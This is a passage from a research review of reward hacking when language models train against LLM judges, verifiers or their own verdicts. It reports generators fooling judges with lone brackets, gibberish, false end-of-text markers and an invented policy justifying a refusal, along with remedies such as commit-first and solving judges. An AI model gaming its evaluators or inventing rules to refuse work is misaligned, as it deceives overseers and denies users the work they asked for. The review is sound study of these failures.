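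The pairings also barely test the case that worried Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the generator. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator did (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model family. Wang compared it with a Qwen2.5 judge that had already reached 0.97 on the damage scale, so a weaker judge could hardly have done worse.

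### Judges that have the correct answer

Wang's judges had to decide whether an answer was right without knowing the right answer. An earlier study, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), found that giving the judge the reference answer does not remove the problem.

Huang and colleagues began with programs that use hand-written rules to compare a final answer with the reference. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers, often because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore added a language model to reconsider whatever the rules had rejected. A generator with seven billion parameters averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with this combination, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone.

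Fine-tuning the judge on labelled examples raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 0.68 to 0.73. However, the fine-tuned judge was a worse source of reward. After about 450 iterations of training the generator, the reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers fell steeply. The generator had learned to submit a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct. The generator's best checkpoint averaged 55.6, and training eventually collapsed.

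*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure on GSM8K, again with a judge that had the true answer in its prompt. The judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the generator filled its answers with brackets and HTML tags. In both studies, the generator could raise its score by confusing the judge, even though the judge had the correct answer. The hand-written rules in Huang and colleagues' system would reject a lone "{", but the judge could then overrule them. On GSM8K, a penalty for drifting far from the starting model limited the gaming, and a penalty on large gradients gave better final results.

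The type of judge also mattered. Huang and colleagues tested a range of models with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were often easy to fool. After fine-tuning, the researchers' own judge accepted 35% of answers that were just authoritative claims of correctness, up from 22%. xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, accepted about 1% or less of each of the main kinds of answer. When they trained a generator against a version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

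One result remained unexplained. Before fine-tuning, the judge had also accepted many of these strings, but the generator never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspected that their generator wasn't strong enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more specific answer: a generator can learn a trick only if it happens to produce it often enough to be rewarded. They predict which trick takes hold first from

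expected rewards per step = *N* × *p* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of answers the generator writes in each training step, *p* is the share of them that use the trick, and *f* is the rate at which the judge accepts it.

In their experiments *N* was 256. The fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' study accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and its untuned predecessor did so on 13%. If 4% of a generator's answers are a lone "{", it can expect those answers to earn about 6.5 rewards per step from the fine-tuned judge and 1.3 from the untuned one. In the main runs, no trick with an expected value below 1.92 rewards per step took hold. The same three starting generators learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the untuned judge in only one.

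Of the 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation, all on hard problems. The first trick to take hold had the highest expected reward in all 12 runs, but it was the trick the judge accepted most often in only six. On hard problems, the trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks because their 1.5-billion-parameter generator almost never produced one by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers). Their formula therefore explains which known trick wins, but explains less about how a generator comes up with a new one. It also doesn't cover the fluent wrong sums in Wang's study, which a weak generator produces all the time without planting. That may be why Wang's judges failed within tens of steps, while Huang and colleagues' judge failed only after hundreds.

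### Rubrics and what they leave out

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a judge often grades answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. A criterion might be that the answer mentions a particular drug interaction. The generator's reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter generator this way on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

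Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It stayed between 15% and 28% with the strong judge and showed no upward trend. The strong judge also led to better results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. The generator trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge ended higher and kept nearly all of its gain.

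Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never made, or accepted answers that were only roughly on topic.

Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the weak-judge medical run with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of bad credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A stronger generator facing the same judge did not game it noticeably more, which fits Wang's emphasis on the judge. But a rubric states much of what a good answer contains, so the judge's own ability to answer the question may matter less here than in mathematics. Each setting also had only one run.

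The panel is expensive, so they looked for a warning sign that doesn't need it. They had the generator answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the generator learns to meet the rubric unaided. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, even where the weak judge's score kept rising to the end. This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that training logs cannot guarantee detection, because the measure also uses the rubric and the generator's ability to follow it. It is not guaranteed to work as well elsewhere.

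The rubric itself was flawed, even with a better judge. The researchers compared the medical generator trained under the strong judge with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. The generator had learned to include more, and some of what it added was wrong. Training the judge to apply such a rubric more accurately would not fix this problem.

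### Answers that also fool the evaluator

All of these measurements rely on a standard that the generator has not learned to beat. For mathematics that standard is an answer key, but for open-ended writing it is usually another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some generators learned to fool both the judge they trained against and the separate model used to evaluate them.

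The experiments used one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models were then fine-tuned to predict those scores and frozen before the generators were trained. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others had also learned to imitate the large model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

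Generators trained against judges that scored immediately followed the usual pattern, ending with near-perfect scores from their own judge and falling scores from the gold-standard judge. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which had helped on GSM8K, did not prevent it either.

The reasoning judges with four and eight billion parameters only seemed to solve the problem, because the generators learned to fool the gold-standard judge. Its scores rose along with those from the training judge, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one generator refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note that the response had "correctly refused the task", and an invented policy banning exactly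 what the user had asked for. The gold-standard judge treated the policy as real and gave the refusal the highest score. The generator used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected, and rewriting the judge's instructions to target it did not help.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. On the creative-writing questions, this eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, while OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 92.4%. A second Llama model, which had trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It earned these scores by inserting false end-of-text markers and made-up requirements that its own answer satisfied. Generators that started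 from two Qwen models scored lower, so the result depends on the starting model.

The judges' training helps explain the deception. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, so an answer that misled one was likely to mislead the other. Reasoning judges trained only on the gold scores, without the reasoning, led to the ordinary pattern, in which the training judge gave high scores and the gold standard gave low ones. When a judge has learned from a stronger model, a small gap between their scores is therefore weak evidence of honest work. The deceptive answers praise the generator's own work and don't flatter the grader or defer to its opinions, so this praise is manipulation rather than sycophancy in the sense used here.

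These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose most robust judge did not reason before its verdict. The difference in tasks may explain this. Comparing a short answer with a reference takes little reasoning, and a chain of reasoning gives the generator more to derail. Assessing an essay takes more reasoning, and without it a judge may have only surface features to go on.

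### From frozen judges to judges that learn

Liu and colleagues conclude that robust judges will probably have to change during development, through adversarial training or updated prompts and rubrics, but they did not test this. The frozen-judge experiments give some idea of how quickly such a judge would have to change. The damage in Wang's runs passed 0.3 after 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing. A judge first updated at step 100 would still be frozen when that happened. Huang and colleagues' judge would have had several hundred iterations before it needed an update, though a step involves a different amount of data in each study.

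Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing an update to the judge. They repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one trick outright. In two of these, the rule blocked the trick that had taken over the original run, but another trick took over instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. The test was hard in one respect, because the researchers had planted 14 tricks and another was always available. A judge that kept learning could in principle learn to reject them all.

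To learn to reject unusual wrong answers, such as a lone "{", a judge would need examples of them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on ordinary right and wrong answers before the generator began training. A verifier that trains alongside the generator would encounter the unusual answers as they appeared, but whether it learned to reject them would depend on something outside the team labelling them as wrong.

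These experiments cannot show whether a verifier rewarded for agreement would learn to accept the generator's mistakes, because a frozen judge is not trained on any reward for its verdicts.

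## Experiments in which a team trains on its own verdicts alone

The smallest team that grades itself is one model in two roles, and it can inflate its own scores without training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of the model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, another rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Both copies had the same rubric. The weights never changed, so any adaptation to the judge happened within the conversation.

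GPT-3.5's scores for its own rewrites rose and then levelled off, while human graders' scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only rubric item on which both kept rising. In one run, feedback from the copy of GPT-3.5 acting as judge called for deeper reflection. The copy acting as author added some general remarks about leadership to the end of a largely unchanged essay, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

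Pan and colleagues also had the same model grade each essay without the conversation, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge and the humans was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge copies saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. Sharing weights was therefore not enough to cause the inflation; the copies also had to share a history. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human ratings of its later essays were rising.

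Scoring GPT-3.5's essays with a fresh copy of the judge was enough to show that their original scores were inflated. This check doesn't work once the team trains on the judge's verdicts, because training can produce answers that fool a fresh copy too.

### One model that answers, grades and trains

Zhou's experiments use DPO to train a model to favor the answers that it accepted itself. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answers 128 grade-school problems and grades its own answers, accepting those that score at least 0.5 out of 1. A second round starts from the updated model. The grading prompt describes a strict grader and includes an instruction to solve the problem independently. The training targets the answers but not the verdicts. A separate program compares the final answers with the answer key, but only to measure the outcome.

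On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of its own answers that the model approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, averaged over three runs. About two-thirds of the final gap between approval rate and accuracy existed before training, so training made an already poor judge considerably worse. In runs of five rounds, the approval rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

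The answers had become more convincing, so a more lenient grader does not explain the result. When Zhou had the original, untrained model grade the new answers to a sample of 128 problems, its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The wrong answers that passed were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter on average than before.

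These answers also fooled judges that had no part in the training. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after it. The other judges on Zhou's panel, Llama and Gemma, also accepted more of them. The Llama judge had the smallest increase, but it also began to reject more of the right answers, so the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 0.27 to 0.08. Over three runs, the panel unanimously accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers. In the first of these runs, all three judges accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not unanimously accepted before training. Of these, 117 had previously been accepted by none of them.

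Zhou then made the panel's unanimous approval the reward. Accuracy did not change, but the panel's false-positive rate rose from 0.41 to 0.73, and the rate for a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 0.56 to 0.85. Training against Llama alone left a gap of 0.40, compared with about 0.61 for self-judging on a sample of the same size, so using a judge from another family seems to have reduced the problem without removing it.

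In Zhou's control run, where known answers replaced the judge, the gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. The matching run on the model's own verdicts raised acceptance by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. Since even perfect feedback improved accuracy so little, this generator had hardly any way to raise acceptance by giving more correct answers.

### What happens when the generator may reason

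Zhou deliberately limited the generator by switching off its extended reasoning and requiring a short structured reply with a final answer and a brief trace. This kept accuracy low on problems that the model can mostly solve. When Zhou let the generators reason at length, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13.

The judge was still easy to fool in that setting. In one such run it accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered truthfully 89% of the time, acceptance was slightly below accuracy. The headline gap of 0.74 is therefore a poor forecast for a team doing work it finds easy, and is more relevant to a team that fails at most of its attempts.

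Chance also plays a part. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model filled both roles, acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed close to 0.24 in all five. In the three runs where acceptance rose, the answers grew longer, unlike Qwen's, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%.

### The commit-first remedy

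Requiring judges to commit to an answer first cut the Qwen judge's false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012 and lowered a Llama judge's rate to 0.035. The Qwen judge's committed answers were right 97% of the time.

Zhou also tried a stricter judge, which solves the problem without seeing the generator's work and accepts only a matching answer. On the full test set, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after the generator had trained to fool the ordinary judge. When Zhou used the stricter judge as the reward in three new training runs, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This prevented gaming, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

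The conditions were favorable. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, which made it nearly as reliable as an answer key, while the generator, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 21%.

The solving judge also kept false positives near 0.5% in three runs with the Gemma generator. In those runs, the solving judge was a Qwen model with up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, while the ordinary judge had 256 for its verdict, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

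### Longer training and majority votes

Accuracy held steady in Zhou's runs, but those runs were short. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that at first improved strongly by training on its own evaluations. The researchers kept training it long after its accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the generator had learned to get a "Yes" for incorrect solutions. Giving the evaluator the known answer on 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also prevented it, but the researchers needed known answers to tell when to stop.

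Some teams replace the judge with a vote, rewarding an answer when it matches the most common answer among the model's own samples. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that learned to put the same wrong answer in the answer box every time, which guaranteed agreement. Its scores on four mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, but its performance on programming and general-knowledge tests stayed much the same. It had apparently learned a trick with the answer format and kept its other abilities. This resembles the equilibrium in peer prediction in which every grader gives the same report.

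### Three systems that report gains

Other teams have improved on outside tests without using known answers as rewards. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) and *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) all add a proposer, a model that writes practice questions and is rewarded for making them challenging. All three papers describe their systems as co-evolving, but they treat the judge very differently.

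| System | Who judges | What trains the judge | Outside tests of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's loop | The generator itself | Nothing directly | Answer key |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | The same weights as the generator and proposer | A reward for correctly formatted output | Reference answers and unit tests |
| J-Zero | A separate reward model, already trained on preferences | Pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced | Reference answers, plus model judges for open-ended tasks |
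| SCOPE | A frozen copy of the starting model | Nothing | Reference answers for short questions, plus model judges for open-ended tasks |

#### Multi-Agent Evolve

In Multi-Agent Evolve, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model plays all three roles. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Half of the generator's reward comes from that score, and the other half comes from putting the answer inside the required tags. The judge's own reward depends only on whether it produces exactly one properly tagged score, so a judge that gave every answer a 10 would earn the maximum.

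The generator still improved. Its average over 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 59.9 in the best setting, and to 58.5 in a setting that began with only 16 questions, which the model had written itself. Unit tests scored the programs, and a separate model with 70 billion parameters graded the other answers against reference answers. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the grading model read only the text inside the answer tags, and training had rewarded the generator for using them.

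Turning off the judge's training lowered the average from 59.9 to 57.2, and Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that training every role is necessary. Since the judge was rewarded only for format, training it probably helped by making its scores more usable. When the judge produced several scores or left out the tags, training often used a neutral value instead. Turning off the generator's training lowered the average slightly less, to 57.8. More than half of the improvement over the starting model therefore did not require training on the judge's approval of answers.

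The judge was more useful for filtering questions. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty can write questions that nobody can solve, so the judge also scored each question and kept weak ones out of the training pool. Removing that filter lowered the average to 56.2, a larger drop than turning off training for any one role caused.

#### J-Zero

J-Zero's judge has outside knowledge from the start because it begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model. The generator and proposer start from Qwen3 base models. Chu and colleagues update the judge during training but don't use its own scores as labels, because that could reinforce its biases. Instead, they build pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it.

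In half of the pairs, the generator's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same task, because the proposer is trained to write hard tasks and isn't rewarded for solving them. The other half use an idea from iterated amplification. The proposer splits a task into subtasks, the generator answers each one, and the proposer combines the answers. The combined answer ranks above the generator's single attempt at the whole task.

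Chu and colleagues checked these rankings with Claude Opus 4.8. The generator's answer beat the proposer's in 88% of comparisons in the first round and in about 66% later. The combined answer won 21% of its comparisons in the first round, passed 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70% to 80%. So only about 55% of the judge's training labels agreed with Claude in the first round.

Ten rounds of training raised the four-billion-parameter generator's average from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, the scores kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, ending at 52.7 and 16.4. Most of the gain on checkable tasks therefore did not require training the judge. Updating the judge helped more on open-ended tasks, but other language models scored those, and Liu and colleagues' invented policies are a reason to treat such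 scores with some caution.

More direct evidence comes from RM-Bench, a separate test of whether a judge ranks pairs of answers correctly. During training, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% overall, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style. A judge that improves on such pairs should be less swayed by polished style.

Chu and colleagues stopped training each method when its average benchmark score on either kind of task began to drop, and they reported the last checkpoint before the decline. Their curves therefore would not show a late collapse like the one in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Known answers also influenced the results, because the benchmark scores that helped determine when to stop depended on them. The gains varied with the starting model. With a three-billion-parameter Llama generator, the overall average rose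 only from 30.6 to 31.7.

#### SCOPE

SCOPE trains only the proposer and the generator. Its judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, but it has information that the generator lacks. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia document, and the judge writes a rubric from the source material. The generator sees only the task and has to search for the relevant facts.

Kwan and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by a GPT model that had no part in training, rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points. On seven sets of short factual questions, the gains were 7.8 to 13.8 points. The factual-question results are stronger evidence because the grader had reference answers to compare with.

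SCOPE needed two safeguards to get these results. The first reduces the reward for answers longer than 1,024 tokens, because the judge tended to favor longer answers. Without it, the Qwen3 generator wrote longer and longer answers and cut its reasoning to make room for them, until training collapsed. Its open-ended average fell from 37.7 at the start to 32.8. The second safeguard rejects tasks that have little to do with the source document or that refer to things the generator could not identify. Without it, the proposer gradually shifted to generic tasks, and the average ended at 37.4. Both weakened versions stayed close to the full system for two rounds and fell behind only in the third. With both safeguards, the average reached 43.1 after three rounds and 44.8 after six.

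The quality of the rubric mattered more than the skill of the model applying it. Varying the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points, but using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8 points. Its rubrics often left out specific facts from the document, so almost any answer on the right topic could satisfy them.

### Whether the gains contradict Zhou's results

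The gains reported for the other three systems don't contradict Zhou's results, because their generators had more room to improve. Zhou's generator could not reason at length and gained only 0.03 in accuracy even from perfect feedback. The other generators could work through a problem and had new practice questions suited to their level. When a generator can produce better answers, even a lenient judge may reinforce them, if it accepts right answers often enough relative to wrong ones.

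Starting accuracy explains only part of the difference. J-Zero's smaller generator initially averaged 44% on mathematics, well above Zhou's 21%, but it still produced plenty of wrong answers that a judge could accept. J-Zero and SCOPE also gave the judge information the generator lacked, through earlier training on preferences or access to a document. Zhou's judge had no such advantage unless it solved the problem itself.

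Some tasks also make checking much easier than solving. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds and Lopez, 2025) reports that self-judging worked on integration problems and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, and an integral by differentiating it. The judge's rewards stayed consistent with formal verification and, combined with practice problems that the model wrote itself, improved a seven-billion-parameter model by 8%. Checking a word problem is not much easier than solving it when the mistake is in the plan, because the judge has to work out what the plan should have been.

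Training the judge explains less of the improvement in these systems than readers might expect from the term "co-evolving." SCOPE improved with a frozen judge, and Multi-Agent Evolve rewarded its judge only for format. Of the three, only J-Zero trained its judge to tell better answers from worse ones, and that training helped.

The studies also measured different things. A benchmark tests the finished generator, while Zhou counted the wrong answers that the judge accepted, and both numbers can rise in the same run. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that both rose in Dr. Zero, a system in which a proposer reads a document and writes a question and an answer. The generator trains by searching for information to answer these questions. The proposer earns the most when only one of the generator's five attempts matches the proposer's answer, and nothing when all or none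 do.

After training, Chen, Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the saved questions and answers against the source documents. With a four-billion-parameter model, the share of comparisons in which both sides agreed on the same wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% over three rounds. With a nine-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. The generators' average scores on seven outside benchmarks still went up, from 38.4% to 40.0% for the smaller model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the larger one.

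The shared errors also limited the generators' performance. Chen, Li and colleagues split the source documents into two groups and trained an extra generator on each. Each extra generator scored only questions from the group it had not trained on, and those scores set the proposer's reward. The training used no known answers. Agreement on wrong answers fell to 3.0% and 3.7%, and the main generators' benchmark averages reached 48.8% and 51.2%. When the extra generator scored questions from documents it had trained on, agreement on wrong answers stayed at 6.4% and 8.7%, so adding another model helped only when its training data was separate.

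## Generators and verifiers trained together with known answers

Known answers give a judge information that the generator's arguments cannot change. Three groups of engineers have used them to train a verifier or reward model in the same run as the generator. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a verifier for reaching the right verdict on mathematics solutions. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating a reward model that would otherwise stay frozen. V1-PairRL, the training method in *V1*, trains one model both to write programs and to judge them. All three groups wanted higher benchmark scores and treated gaming as an obstacle, so they give only a sentence or two to some of the failures that matter most to this report.

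| System | What rewards the generator | What trains the verifier or reward model | Failure reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL Tango | The reference answer, plus the verifier's verdict on each step | Whether its final verdict matches the reference answer, plus format | The verifier rejects everything | Described |
| Cooper | A reward model that reads the reference answer | Pairs of right and wrong solutions | Accuracy collapses if the reward model is frozen | Measured |
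| V1-PairRL | Unit tests | How close its scores come to the test results | The verifier scores everything 0.5; the generator writes empty programs | Described |

### RL Tango

Tango uses two models with seven billion parameters each. The generator starts from a Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics, and the verifier from the general-purpose version, which is worse at mathematics. The generator writes its solution in marked steps. The verifier comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. After the verifier has a warm-up of 40 training steps, the generator is updated three times for every verifier update.

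The generator earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Each of its *K* steps also earns 1/*K* if the verifier marks it correct and −1/*K* if not. Training converts the two kinds of reward into separate advantages and blends them:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage.

With GRPO, Zha and colleagues lower α from 0.1 to 0.001 over training, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. The verifier's early influence is greater than the starting value suggests, because each step's advantage adds up the normalized rewards for that step and all later ones. If all ten steps of a solution and its final answer score one standard deviation above average, the verifier initially contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the first step's advantage, and the final answer contributes 0.9. When α reaches 0.001, the verifier contributes only 0.01.

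The verifier matters most on questions where all five of the generator's attempts fail. Every attempt scores zero against the reference answer, so only the verifier's step verdicts separate them. While α is still large, a wrong solution with persuasive steps could gain from this, much as the Sun City solution did.

The verifier earns 1 if its final verdict is right, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nothing checks its verdicts on individual steps, even though those verdicts are used to reward the generator. In one of Zha and colleagues' examples, the question asks for how many integers *n* an expression containing log *n* is a real number. The generator answered 1,000, but the correct count is 901, and the verifier rightly rejected the solution. It also marked a step as incorrect for not calling a fraction negative, although the step had concluded that the fraction was negative.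 The step's reasoning was muddled, but the verifier did not object to that. The verifier would have earned the same reward if it had judged the step sensibly.

#### A verifier that rejects everything

Early in training most solutions are wrong, so a verifier can get high reward by rejecting everything. Zha and colleagues write that their verifier quickly learned to do this under ordinary GRPO, and that its verdicts on individual steps then gave the generator poor guidance. They give no curve or numbers showing this change.

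To correct it, they weight the verifier's advantage on each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions of the same kind, right or wrong. If 80 of 100 solutions are wrong, each right solution gets twice the weight of a wrong one, since √80 ÷ √20 = 2. The wrong solutions together then count for twice as much as the right ones, instead of four times as much. The verifier still does better by rejecting everything than by approving everything, but it now gains more from recognizing the right solutions.

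#### Benchmark gains

After 200 generator steps, Tango averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a generator trained on the reference answers alone. Gains were about the same with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. On four benchmarks outside mathematics, the average rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. Some of the tests are small. Accuracy doubled on AIME 2025, for example, but only from three to six correct answers on 30 competition problems. The comparison also counts only the generator's steps, which leaves out the compute used to run and train the verifier.

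The verifier also improved, even in its verdicts on individual steps, which had not been checked. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the errors in worked solutions, it scored 43.9. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 32.6, and a mathematics model ten times larger scored 45.5.

Zha and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on joining the last letters of a list of words, a task where a program could label every step. With joint training, the generator reached its highest accuracy and the verifier's step verdicts improved steadily. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 training steps and ended up less accurate than one trained without a verifier. They attribute this to inaccurate feedback and do not report that the generator learned to exploit the frozen verifier. The experiment is therefore evidence that training the verifier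 alongside the generator gives better guidance, but not that it makes the verifier harder to game.

### Do sampled verdicts resist gaming?

Zha and colleagues claim that their verifier is harder to game because it writes its verdicts as text, sampled with some randomness, instead of computing a fixed score. This means the same solution might pass on one reading and fail on the next. However, they did not compare sampled and fixed verdicts with everything else held constant. Tango did beat PRIME, which also updates its verifier during training but uses fixed scores. But PRIME trains its verifier by supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, so either difference could explain the result.

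One reason to doubt the claim is that randomness changes individual rewards but not their average. If a persuasive wrong step passes 90% of readings and a plain wrong step passes 30%, the persuasive one still earns three times as many approvals in the long run. Sampling adds noise to the rewards, so the generator may learn more slowly, but the rewards still favor persuasive wrong steps over plain ones.

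*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. To explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, the model had to cite the features of the request that mattered. The policy was a program with 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer could determine those features exactly. Training on a reward based on these exact answers raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

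The researchers then trained the same model against deliberately flawed verifiers. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it could not penalize unnecessary ones. The score from this verifier reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three had determined the decision. Verifiers with random errors weakened the training but did not cause this inflation. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the runs with other models and settings, the effects went in the same direction but varied in size.

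*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also reports that hacking increases when a verifier makes the same error across many prompts. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. If a trick works on every question, training reinforces it on every question, and sampling the verdicts does not change which tricks these are.

Written reasoning may even add a weakness, as it seemed to for the judges that Huang and colleagues tested. Size alone did not prevent this. A general Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters was fooled by an average of 1.2% of the researchers' manipulative answers, but the mathematics version of the same size was fooled by 12.0%. These verifiers were frozen, whereas Tango's could in principle unlearn such mistakes because it loses reward for them. Still, if Tango's generator did little gaming, that was probably less because of sampling than because the reference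 answer always contributed to the generator's reward and the verifier's share of that reward shrank almost to nothing.

### Cooper

Cooper depends much more on a learned judge. The generator's entire reward comes from a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, which reads the question, the reference answer and the solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues wanted a learned judge because hand-written rules miss many right answers. On a test set, the rule-based checker Math-Verify accepted 345 of the 549 correct solutions, along with 15 incorrect ones.

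Each training step updates the generator and then the reward model. The generator writes 16 solutions to a question, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the generator. The reward model then trains on a pair of solutions to the same question. The right one comes from the generator's 16 and has passed Math-Verify. The wrong one comes from an assistant model, which rewrites the right solution with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again. Training widens the difference between the two scores by minimizing

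loss = −log σ(score of right solution − score of wrong solution),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model skips questions that yield no valid pair.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, worked out from the individual scores.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
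|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(Hong and colleagues print 38.9% for the frozen Qwen run, which does not match its five scores.)

The frozen reward model failed even though it was given the reference answer and had judged 89% of test cases correctly. Around step 120 of the Qwen run, its scores jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped. When the reward model kept training, its scores stayed around 0.5 and accuracy continued to rise. This is the only one of the three reports that measures a generator gaming a frozen judge and shows that updating the judge prevents it.

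Using an updated judge worked only slightly better than using no learned judge, though. Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by half a point with each generator, and Hong and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether a difference that small is reliable. Math-Verify alone also avoided the collapse, so this setting hardly needed a learned judge.

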